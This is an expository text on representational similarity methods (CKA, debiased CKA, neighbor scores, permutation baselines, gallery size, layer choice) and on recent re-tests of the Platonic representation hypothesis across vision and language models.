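Suppose two models are compared on 1,000 sentences, 100 from each of ten Wikipedia articles. In each model, a sentence's ten nearest neighbors are a random draw from the other 99 sentences in its article. The models then share about 10/99 of their neighbors, a score of 0.10. Shuffling all 1,000 sentences to estimate chance agreement breaks up the articles and gives 10/999, or 0.01. The models' score is ten times this estimate only because both models group sentences by article.

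To test for agreement beyond that, the researcher can shuffle sentences only within their articles, which raises the chance level to 0.10 and removes the apparent effect. The researcher can also keep each article's sentences together and shuffle the articles, which tests whether the models agree about how articles relate to one another. This needs a fair number of articles. With four, there are only 24 possible orders, so the p-value couldn't go below about 0.04.

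Beating a shuffle is also a fairly weak test, because the remaining agreement can be coarse, as *Back into Plato's Cave* and *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) both find.

### Debiased CKA

There is a more direct remedy for CKA, which is to leave out the diagonal. Kornblith and colleagues included this version in an update to their original paper. Simply deleting the diagonal isn't quite enough, because the usual centering mixes each input's self-similarity into the rest of the table. Debiased CKA therefore sets the diagonal of each similarity table to zero and centers the remaining entries as follows:

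K̃(i, j) = K(i, j) − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/[(n − 1)(n − 2)]

Rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole table. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two adjusted tables, divided by the square root of the product of the two tables' sums of squares. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about zero for unrelated representations.

On the brain data, Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was near zero for random and shuffled responses but positive for correctly matched brain scans. In those scans, it also recovered a familiar pattern in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later ones. MEG, a second kind of recording, showed no alignment with the networks after debiasing, although ordinary CKA had suggested some.

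Some researchers now use debiased CKA as their main score, with good reason. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a representation or shuffling the pairing raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

In simulations with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that their shuffling method and debiased CKA gave closely matching results. Debiased CKA is faster and doesn't force weak similarities to zero. The shuffling method works for other scores, provides a p-value, and can account for a search over layers. Neither method corrects for recording only some of a layer's units, which Chun and colleagues show makes debiased CKA too low.

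### Re-testing the Platonic representation hypothesis

Chance similarity is a particular worry for the claim that models converge as they become more capable. More capable language models tend to have vectors with more dimensions, which could raise their raw CKA with vision models even if the two kinds of model had learned nothing more in common.

Gröger and colleagues tested this in an ICML 2026 paper. They used the 1,024 pictures and captions from the original experiment and compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. Vector lengths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. On isotropic data, two models at the bottom of that range would score 0.16 by chance, and two at the top would score 0.89.

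For each pair they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and corrected it by shuffling. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by ability:

| Score | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbor score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
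| Neighbor score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Debiased CKA already has a chance level near zero, so its further drop probably comes from the part of the correction that accounts for the search over layers.

These figures describe trends in similarity, not its amount. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance at the 5% level on both CKA and the neighbor score. The re-test gives little evidence, on this sample, that the layouts of vision and language models become more alike as language models improve, but it therefore doesn't show that the models lack a common overall layout.

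They also checked whether models agree on how close the neighbors are, using a version of CKA in which similarity falls off so rapidly with distance that only very close inputs count. Raw scores were near 1.0, but corrected scores were about zero, and for most pairs the p-value was above 0.05. The raw scores were high because of the diagonal of each model's similarity table. If similarity falls off fast enough, each input is similar only to itself, so every model's table looks the same, with large values only on the diagonal.

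Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbors, but the reverse is not true. A smaller test with videos and captions gave a similar result, although the neighbor score rose with language ability only for the larger video models.

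The paper notes that similarity has no true scale to check the corrected scores against, so they are evidence for or against convergence but not proof. Its guarantees also depend on exchangeability, so grouped inputs would need restricted shuffles. The paper identifies the main open question as why neighborhoods should converge when the overall geometry doesn't.

The sample is also limited because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, from three families. Even if the 12 were independent, a correlation of 0.45 across them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.81, which is compatible with both no trend and a strong one.

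*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) repeated the comparison with its own set of models, and its results suggest that the contrast is real but smaller. In the original results, CKA's correlation fell by 0.41 and the neighbor score's by 0.01, a difference of 0.40. The new comparison found a difference of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.26. It did confirm that the corrected CKA trend disappeared or reversed within three families of language models.

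Researchers also disagree about whether the similarity that survives should be called "local". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that CKA and the neighbor score differ both in how much of the layout they cover and in whether they depend on exact similarities.

To separate the two, the authors built a score that compares whole layouts but ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length, and measured the share of links that two models had in common. This score still rose with ability after the same correction. The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, and the same happened with shared neighbors. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both near and far, but much less on distances.

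*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. In its own models, overlap between trees correlated at 0.96 with agreement on the single nearest neighbor, so the new score may be largely another measure of neighborhoods. Both sides accept that models agree better on which inputs are neighbors than on exact distances, but it is less clear whether the agreement extends beyond neighborhoods.

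### Judging whether a sample is large enough

The chance formula gives a first estimate of how many inputs a study needs. Keeping the chance level of ordinary linear CKA below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per effective direction. That is 950 inputs for a participation ratio of 50 and about 78,000 for 4,096 equal directions.

A more reliable check is to compute the score on growing subsamples, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 inputs, and see whether it levels off. For the isotropic pair with a true CKA of 0.25 and vectors of length 4,096, ordinary CKA would be 0.85 with 1,024 inputs, 0.75 with 2,048, 0.63 with 4,096 and 0.50 with 8,192. A steady fall like this means the sample is still too small or the researcher should switch to a debiased score.

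A flat curve can be misleading. If the vectors have many more dimensions than the sample has inputs, the score can stay close to 1 for a while even when the models are unrelated. Unrelated isotropic models, for example, score 0.98 with 100 inputs and 0.95 with 200. Plotting the shuffled scores on the same graph reveals this, because they will be just as high. The neighbor score needs different treatment because it may never level off. With k fixed, it measures closer and closer neighbors as the gallery grows.

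Resampling shows how much a score depends on which inputs were drawn. The researcher repeatedly draws a subset of the inputs, recomputes the score from scratch and looks at the spread. She has to resample inputs rather than pairs of inputs, because the 499,500 distances among 1,000 sentences all come from the same sentences, and treating them as independent would make the uncertainty look far too small. If the inputs come in groups, she should draw whole groups.

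The usual bootstrap inflates the neighbor score because it draws inputs with replacement. Each input has on average about one extra copy in the new sample, and that copy is its nearest neighbor in both models. With k = 10, this adds roughly 0.1 to the score, which is large compared with the highest score in the original experiment, 0.16. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids the problem, though scores vary more across smaller subsets than across full samples. If scores on subsets of 1,000 from a sample of 10,000 have a standard deviation of 0.02, the full sample's standard error is about 0.02 × √(1,000/10,000), or 0.006.

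Resampling can't detect bias. If unrelated models score 0.80 because there are only 1,024 inputs, other samples of 1,024 will also give about 0.80, and the narrow spread will make a meaningless score look precise. A study therefore needs to measure the score between unrelated models as well as resample its inputs.

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues tested how sample size affects similarity scores. They took 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared the scores at each size with those at the next. Linear CKA was stable from 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. A version of CKA that gives more weight to close inputs needed 30,000, and even then it varied slightly more between samples than linear CKA did. They attribute this to fine details of individual images, which affect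 local similarity more than they affect the overall layout.

The 10,000 images were spread evenly over 1,000 classes. The same number of photos from ten classes would vary far less, and a stable score on them would be weak evidence of the score on the rest of ImageNet.

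## Sample density and one-to-one pairing

Adding inputs usually makes an estimate more precise, but it also changes what the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score measures, because with k fixed, the score compares smaller neighborhoods. If the gallery is a random sample of n inputs, an input's k nearest neighbors are roughly the closest k/n of the whole population. With k = 10, that is the closest 1% for a gallery of 1,024 and the closest 0.001% for a gallery of a million. Two models can easily have similar neighbors at the 1% scale but different ones at the 0.001% scale.

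### Adding dogs to the animal example

The five animal words in the first section had a score of 0.7 with k = 2. Suppose we add four words for dogs to the gallery:

| New word | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| puppy | (−3.2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| hound | (−3, 0.5) | (3, 0) |
| poodle | (−3.4, −0.8) | (3, 3) |
| terrier | (−3.9, −0.5) | (5, 3) |

In both models, all four new words are closer to "dog" than "cat" and "wolf" are. The two nearest to "dog" are now "puppy" and "hound" in model A, and "poodle" and "terrier" in model B. The models used to have the same two nearest neighbors for "dog" and now have none in common, even though each model's new neighbors are better matches than the old ones.

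With nine words, each word has eight possible neighbors instead of four. If we double k as well, both models' lists for "dog" contain all four new words, and agreement is complete again. The table gives the share of neighbors in common for each of the original words:

| Word | 5 words, k = 2 | 9 words, k = 2 | 9 words, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/2 | 0/2 | 4/4 |
| cat | 2/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| wolf | 1/2 | 0/2 | 2/4 |
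| shark | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/4 |
| jellyfish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/4 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The score falls almost to chance when k is fixed at 2, but hardly changes when k is proportional to the number of possible neighbors. The models represent the same words as dogs but differ in how they represent the relationships among those dogs.

### From 1,024 inputs to 15 million

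*Back into Plato's Cave*, which Sophia Koepke wrote with Alexei Efros and two others, ran this kind of test on the pictures and captions from the original experiment. The team kept the 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbors in larger galleries, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the wider web. The main comparison was between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model, OpenLLaMA, with three billion parameters:

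| Gallery | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

As the gallery grew, the average number of neighbors that a picture and its caption shared, out of ten (k = 10), fell from 1.35 to 0.08. The chance level fell even faster, so the final overlap of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times what unrelated models would score. The team considers the comparison with chance irrelevant, because two identical representations would agree on neighbors in a gallery of any size.

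Nearest neighbors did become closer with the million-pair gallery. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for pictures and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions. But the two models can still choose different neighbors. In the paper's example of a car photo, the vision model finds a car in the same pose in a dense gallery, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Both are good matches, but they belong to different picture-caption pairs.

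A drop like this would mean little if every pair of models lost agreement in a large gallery. The team therefore compared models that process the same kind of data, on galleries of up to a million items. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement is easier within a family because the models share most of their training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP have less of their training in common and scored lower. But no same-modality score fell by more than about half, while the score between pictures and text fell about fiftyfold.

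The alignment score between pictures and text stayed stable across gallery sizes when k, the number of neighbors compared, was always 1% of the gallery. That means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbors in a gallery of a million pairs. In a gallery of that size, more capable language models were no longer clearly more aligned with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = 10,000.

The drop doesn't seem to come from another feature of the setup. It remained when the team reselected the best layers at each gallery size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Having Gemini rewrite the million captions to an average length of 478 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the gallery grew. Text-video and text-audio comparisons, in galleries of up to 100,000, showed the same pattern.

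Large galleries also contain many duplicates, which inflate the score just as the bootstrap's repeated inputs do. The team reduced each picture to a 64-bit fingerprint of its broad pattern of light and dark, and treated two pictures as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as the 2,716 that read "coat of arms". This cut the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million pairs to 2.4 million, from which they drew the million pairs. Some copies remained, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently, and these accounted for most of the matches in the paper's large-gallery examples. Agreement about distinct pictures is therefore probably lower than 0.008.

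### Fifty-five language models

The same paper tested whether the original trend predicts the alignment of newer models. It compared 55 language models with four sizes of DINOv2, again using the 1,024-pair gallery with k = 10. For each of six benchmarks, the team fitted a straight line to 19 models from the original study and used it to predict the alignment of 36 newer ones. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, 0 means the line did no better than predicting the newer models' average every time, and a negative value means it did worse.

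| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

Newer models that beat the best of the original 19 on the last four benchmarks were generally no more aligned with DINOv2 than that model was, which suggests that the negative R² doesn't just reflect a slower rise in alignment. Extra training after pretraining doesn't explain this, because newer models without it also departed from the line. With RSA and CKA, both corrected by shuffling, R² was negative on all six benchmarks.

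Alignment therefore seems to have leveled off in the original setup, which uses a fixed set of vision models and short, often uninformative captions. The captions may partly explain the plateau, since *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that the trend continues with better ones.

### Coarse and fine structure on ImageNet

ImageNet's labels let researchers separate agreement about categories from agreement within them. The team gave DINOv2 the 50,000 validation images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and gave 12 language models Gemini's descriptions of those images, written at several lengths. For comparison, they also measured how well vision models agreed with one another.

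Agreement between pictures and text reached 83% to 92% of the yardstick when scored with CKA, but only 51% to 58% when scored with RSA using a rank correlation. Longer captions raised the scores up to a length of somewhere between 100 and 250 words, after which the scores levelled off well below the yardstick. Detail missing from the captions can therefore explain only part of the gap.

The paper concludes that the two kinds of model agree on coarse structure and differ on fine structure. Its RSA scores support this less strongly than one might expect, because relative agreement hardly differs between the two levels. Within classes, agreement between pictures and text was 77% to 85% of the yardstick. Between class averages, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 found for the least similar pair of vision models.

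Better evidence comes from a test in which the team kept only the few directions in which each model's representations vary most, then added the others back. The RSA correlation between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. When both models handled the same kind of data, it fell by at most 0.02. The extra directions contained structure that the two models arranged differently. They weren't noise, because adding them brought each model's layout steadily closer to its own full layout.

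Much of that disagreement was within classes. Across the 12 language models, the correlation fell by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images but only by 0.05 to 0.08 when the team replaced each class with its average. CKA changed by 0.01 in the same test, since the top three directions account for 80% of its weight. CKA can therefore be high despite considerable disagreement about detail.

### Many captions for one picture

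The original experiment paired each picture with one caption, but most pictures have many valid captions, and most captions fit many pictures. Even in the Wikipedia data, 24.6% of pictures came with more than one caption, and 7.1% of captions came with more than one picture.

*Back into Plato's Cave* tested the effect on a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The team began with one counterpart per item and added the others gradually, without changing the queries:

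| Test | Neighbor score, k = 10 | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 12 images per prompt | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | 0.56–0.59 throughout | 0.63–0.66 throughout |
| From 1 to 11 captions per image | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 | 0.37–0.40 throughout | 0.47–0.50 throughout |

The neighbor score fell about tenfold while the other two scores barely changed, probably because images made from the same prompt resemble one another. Each prompt has 12 images, so the other 11 can fill all ten places in an image's list of neighbors. The prompt's own list contains only neighbors from other prompts, because the method removes copies of the query's text. The score could therefore be 0 even if the two models represented the relationships between prompts identically.

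For this reason, the paper treats the decline as partly a flaw of the measure. The decline isn't limited to generated data, since a similar one occurred with real Wikipedia pictures and captions when the number of counterparts rose from one to five. The drop in large galleries is different because the pairs there are still one to one and same-modality scores fall much less.

The team also tried a score that lets k vary. For each query, they measured the distance to its kth nearest neighbor in the smallest gallery. As the gallery grew, they counted everything within that distance as a neighbor, treated all counterparts of the same item as one, and divided the number of shared neighbors by the number that appeared in either list. This score stayed stable in the same tests, as expected if only the density had changed.

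Averaging is a simpler remedy. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that averaging the vectors of several captions for one image, or of several images for one caption, consistently raised alignment. Averaging may help by reducing variation that images and captions don't share. Suppose half the variance in a set of caption vectors comes from what the images show and half from each writer's choice of words and details. If those choices are independent, averaging five captions per image cuts the variance they cause to a fifth, and the images' share of the total rises from 50% to 83%.

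*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) extends this to a general criticism of raw scores. A low score can mean that two models represent different things, or that one caption is an unreliable measurement of what the language model represents about a scene. The reliability of a single caption varied about threefold between language models, and images were far more reliable than single captions. Some differences in scores between language models may therefore reflect how they handle individual captions.

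Even after correction, pictures and text weren't perfectly aligned, and the size of the gap depended on the models. On COCO, a set of captioned photos, the language model Pythia-6.9B aligned with the largest DINOv2 about as well as the best vision model from another family did, while BLOOM-7B1 was clearly behind. Whether language models fall short of the alignment between vision models also depends partly on which vision models are compared.

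### Whether ten neighbors among 1,024 are local

Gröger and colleagues, who concluded that models converge on local neighborhoods, describe k = 10 as measuring immediate neighbors and fine detail. In support, they note that scores rose most clearly with ability at k = 10 and that the rise flattened at k = 100.

*Back into Plato's Cave* replies that ten neighbors among 1,024, or about the closest 1%, are a coarse measure. An input's nearest neighbor in a random sample of that size would be roughly its thousandth nearest among a million. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so the closest 1% has room for ten whole classes. A language model and a vision model could have similar neighborhoods because both group dogs together, even if they differ on which breeds are alike.

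Much of the dispute comes from using "local" without specifying a scale. The closest 1% is local compared with the overall layout that CKA measures, but coarse compared with the difference between two breeds. Most of the results are compatible once the scale is explicit. Gröger and colleagues held the gallery fixed and tested whether agreement rises with ability, while the later paper mainly tested what happens when the gallery grows. However, the evidence doesn't support convergence on local neighborhoods at every scale, because in the million-pair gallery both the agreement at k = 10 and its trend with ability largely disappeared.

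The later paper also argues that the local agreement, which remained after the permutation correction, and the global agreement, which disappeared, are "different views of the same coarse overlap". This is harder to accept, because if the two scores measured the same thing, the correction should have affected both trends similarly.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, attributes the difference to exact distances instead of scale. In its stricter scores, each shared neighbor, or shared link in the models' spanning trees, counts in full if the models give it the same distance and counts for less the more the distances differ. The formula for the weight is

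w = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

after adjusting each model's distances for overall scale. A smaller τ is stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other has a weight of about 0.39. The table shows how much of the original score remained, on average, over 204 pairs of models:

| Strictness | Shared neighbors | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
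| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The two columns fall almost together, so on these inputs the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between neighbors and the tree. This helps explain why CKA, which depends on exact similarities, behaved differently from the neighbor score. But the experiment used the same 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so it doesn't show how models arrange fine detail. The tree has the same limitation as the neighbor score, because its links also get shorter as more items are added to a gallery.

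Comparing coarse and fine structure fairly requires the same number of inputs at both levels. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, did this with DINOv2 and two language models. They divided the inputs into clusters, then measured how similarly the models arranged the cluster centers and how similarly they arranged the same number of points inside individual clusters. The arrangements of the centers matched substantially better on all four measures. Isola, a co-author, helped propose the original hypothesis, so researchers on both sides of the dispute have now found that image and text models match better in coarse structure than in fine structure.

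The main experiment in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* shows that this coarse agreement is useful for narrowing down which caption belongs to a picture, though usually not for identifying the exact one. The method matched a vision model's representations to a language model's without any examples of correct picture-caption pairs. On average, about 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs.

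### Choosing k and the gallery

A neighbor score needs at least two numbers beside it, k and the size of the gallery. Their ratio gives the scale of the comparison, and different claims call for different choices:

| Claim | Suitable k and gallery |
|---|---|
| Two models agree on broad groups | k as a fixed share of the gallery, such as 1%, at several gallery sizes |
| Two models agree on fine distinctions | A small fixed k in a large gallery without duplicates, next to the score of two models of the same kind of data |
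| One pair of models is more alike than another | The same queries, gallery and k for both pairs |
| Agreement rises with ability | A small fixed k and a proportional k, both in a large gallery |

How large a gallery needs to be depends on the distinction being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models agree about kinds of terrier, and terriers make up 0.1% of the population. A random gallery of 1,024 inputs will contain about one terrier. With k = 10, the gallery would need well over 10,000 inputs before a terrier's nearest neighbors could all be terriers. Drawing a gallery of only terriers may take less work, if the researcher limits the claim to terriers.

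Neighbor scores from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare. Schnaus and colleagues matched two kinds of measurement of the same 1,047 cells fairly well, although the neighbor score was only 0.04. Their comparison of tissue images and MRI scans used only 123 samples and had a score of 0.14, but the method matched them no better than chance. With a fixed number of neighbors k, a smaller dataset has coarser neighborhoods and a higher chance level, and both can raise its score. CKA predicted the success of the matching much better than the neighbor score did.

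*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes another option, the triplet similarity index, which doesn't need a k. It takes three inputs at a time and checks whether the two models agree on which of the other two is closer to the first. For the original five animal words, the models agree on 22 of 30 comparisons, or 0.73. The chance level is 0.5 for any number of inputs, and a perfect score means the models share all their neighbors at every k. Adding randomly drawn inputs makes the estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

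The index still mostly measures coarse structure. Only about one random triplet in a million has its second and third inputs both among the 0.1% of inputs closest to the first. Two models could therefore disagree about every such triplet and still have an index very close to 1. To test fine distinctions, a researcher would have to select triplets of similar inputs and report the index for those triplets separately.

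## Choosing layers

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and a researcher who wants a single similarity score has to choose among them. The four usual choices support different claims:

| Choice | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer of each model | The representations from which the models compute their outputs are similar | The last layer may be specialized for the training task |
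| A fixed relative depth, such as 75% | The models are similar at that depth | The same percentage can be a different stage of processing in each model |
| Every pair of layers, shown as a table | Similarity follows a certain pattern across depth | There is no single score |
| The best-matching pair | Some layer in one model resembles some layer in the other | Searching for the best pair inflates its score |

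Huh and colleagues used the best-matching pair, so their top score of 0.16 supports only the last of these claims.

A researcher who fixes a layer in advance can still check whether the result holds at others. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models at the second-to-last layer. Alignment between the models, measured with RSA, was lower for sentences that share a syntactic form (0.33) than for a broader set of sentences (0.48). Of the five kinds of sentence groups tested, the syntactic kind had the lowest alignment at every depth, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

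Repeating a comparison at other depths can also give a reason for caution. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared attitude prompts with control prompts mainly at 75% depth, then repeated the comparison at 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The location and direction of the differences varied between models, and every 95% interval included zero.

### Matching layers in 24 language models

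Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made the full table for every pair of 24 language models from five developers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inputs were 2,048 random texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that are mostly news articles. They recorded the vector of each text's last token at the end of every layer, then computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score with k = 10.

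They illustrate the result with a text about training for ice climbing, and count how many of its ten nearest neighbors two layers share:

| Layers compared | Neighbors in common |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B layer 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 30 and Gemma-2-9B layer 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 10 and Llama-3.1-8B layer 30 | 0 of 10 |

By chance, two lists would share about 0.05 neighbors on average. Two models from different companies therefore agreed closely at both stages, while Llama's own list changed completely from one stage to the other. Many of the neighbors in the first comparison end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so those layers may be responding to that ending rather than to the subject. Wolfram and Schein found no such feature in the second comparison. Even if there is one, it would not explain why separately trained models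 pick up the same superficial features at the same stages.

In the full tables, the high scores form a diagonal band from the first layers of both models to the last. A layer's best match in another model is usually at a similar relative depth. The models' representations go through a similar sequence of arrangements, spread over however many layers each model has.

Relative depth is only an approximate guide. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the first pair in the example is at 31% and 48% depth. The mismatch can be larger when the models differ more in size. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers) correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one. If layer 15 matches layer 15, the relative depths are 19% in Llama and 47% in Mistral. Matching by relative depth would instead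 pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 38.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need a similar number of layers to parse a text, but that small models can compress the more abstract work that follows into fewer layers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matches all the layers of two models jointly and lets one layer correspond to several. It found the same diagonal pattern, and single layers of shallower models matched several consecutive layers of deeper ones, which supports the idea of compression.

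### Testing for the diagonal band

To test whether the band could be an accident, Wolfram and Schein first defined it. Let i be a layer of the deeper model, which has n layers, and j a layer of the shallower one, which has m. The pair is in the band if

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

So layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is in the band with layers 10 to 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For all 276 pairs of models, the average score was higher inside the band than outside it.

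An ordinary t-test of this difference would treat every cell of the table as independent evidence. But all the scores in a row involve the same layer, and adjacent layers of a model resemble each other because each one adds its result to the output of the layer before. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, which preserves the resemblance between adjacent cells while scrambling the larger pattern:

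1. Take overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells from the table, wrapping around at the edges.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and use them to fill a new table of the same size.
3. Compute the difference between the average scores inside and outside the band in the new table.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of scrambled tables in which the difference is at least as large as in the real one.

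The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 by 10. The 276 tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim is that every pair has a band, and one failure would have been enough to reject it. But the procedure resamples cells rather than texts, so it can't show whether the band would appear on other kinds of text.

### Other kinds of text

Wolfram and Schein looked into that separately, with movie reviews, Wikipedia introductions, exam questions, instructions, and books in English and German. The band generally persisted on other web text, such as the movie reviews. Three other comparisons gave different patterns:

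| Inputs | Pattern |
|---|---|
| English book passages in one model and their German translations in the other | Lower similarity and a weak band, with the middle layers most similar |
| Instructions, in Gemma-2-9B and a version of it trained to follow instructions | Much lower similarity in the late layers |
| Random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks | No band; early and late layers all resembled one another, and middle layers were dissimilar between models |

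The two versions of Gemma had a strong band at every depth on web text. A researcher who compared only their last layers would therefore conclude that the extra training had a large effect if she used instructions as inputs, but a small one if she used news articles.

In the early and late layers, a random string's neighbors were mostly strings that ended in the same few characters, such as "Uc". Researchers who reported only the best-matching pair of layers could find high similarity on both random strings and web text, and miss that different patterns produced the two scores.

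### Where useful information peaks

An intermediate layer is often more useful than the last layer, which is a common default. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the representations at every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often about halfway through the model. They suggest that the last layer is overly specialized for the training task, such as predicting the next token.

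A more recent comparison, *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), found a smaller advantage. The best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points on average over 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset, task and data split. The last layer is one of the candidates, so this gain can't be negative, and some of it may be luck. The paper also tested a method that picks a layer from the geometry of its representations, without using the task's labels. That method gained 1.2 points, which better indicates what a researcher could expect in practice.

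Most vision models behave differently. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose up to the last layer in four vision transformers, including DINOv2 and MAE. The exception was AIM, which peaked at an intermediate layer. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and they conclude that next-item prediction produces the peak. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern in their text tasks also held for BERT, which learns to fill in missing words.

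Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, found a similar contrast with a measure called the information imbalance. For each of N inputs, they find its nearest neighbor in representation A and look up how that neighbor ranks by distance in representation B:

Δ(A → B) = 2/(N − 1) × average rank in B

The result is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbors are also near in B, and about 1 if A gives no information about B. Unlike the scores above, it can change when A and B are swapped.

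Researchers used 1,000 pairs of different photos from the same ImageNet category and measured how well the layout of the first photos' representations predicted that of the second photos' at each layer. They reported this as an imbalance, which is lower when the prediction is better. In DINOv2, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 near the last layer. In image-gpt, which predicts the next pixel, it fell to about 0.65 at 42% depth and then rose to about 0.85. Comparing the two models at their last layers instead of their best layers would therefore widen the gap between them from about 0.30 to about 0.50.

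The same layers matched captions best. Acevedo and colleagues compared the language model DeepSeek-V3's representations of captions, taken at 60% depth, with every layer of the vision models. From text to image, the imbalance was lowest at the last layer of DINOv2 (0.10) and at about 40% depth in image-gpt (0.40). A study that compared only the last layers of many vision models with a language model would therefore underestimate how well image-gpt and similar models match it.

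Intermediate layers also usually match brain activity best, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 studies that compared models with brain scans. But the best-matching layer varied. Among text models, LLaMA peaked fairly early and OPT about three-quarters of the way through. The match improved steadily with depth in the speech model Whisper, while a study of video models found that it declined from early layers to late ones. The review cautions that the studies used different data and methods, so these results show only qualitative patterns and don't justify a standard depth for every model.

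Reading a few layers is a compromise between one layer and all of them. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, read one early, one intermediate and one late layer in three language models. For each text, they estimated the number of independent directions in which its neighbors vary, then tried to predict that number from 46 features, such as sentence length and word frequency. The table shows the share of variance that the features explained (R²):

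| Model | Early | Intermediate | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Measuring three layers is enough to show that the relationship is stronger at the intermediate layer than at the other two, but not where it peaks. In Pythia, the peak could be anywhere between layers 2 and 31.

### Useful layers and similar layers

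Usefulness and similarity are different criteria, so the most useful layers in two models may not be the most similar ones. A layer is useful for a task if a simple method can extract the answer from its representations. Two layers are similar if they arrange the inputs in the same way, even if that arrangement doesn't help with any task.

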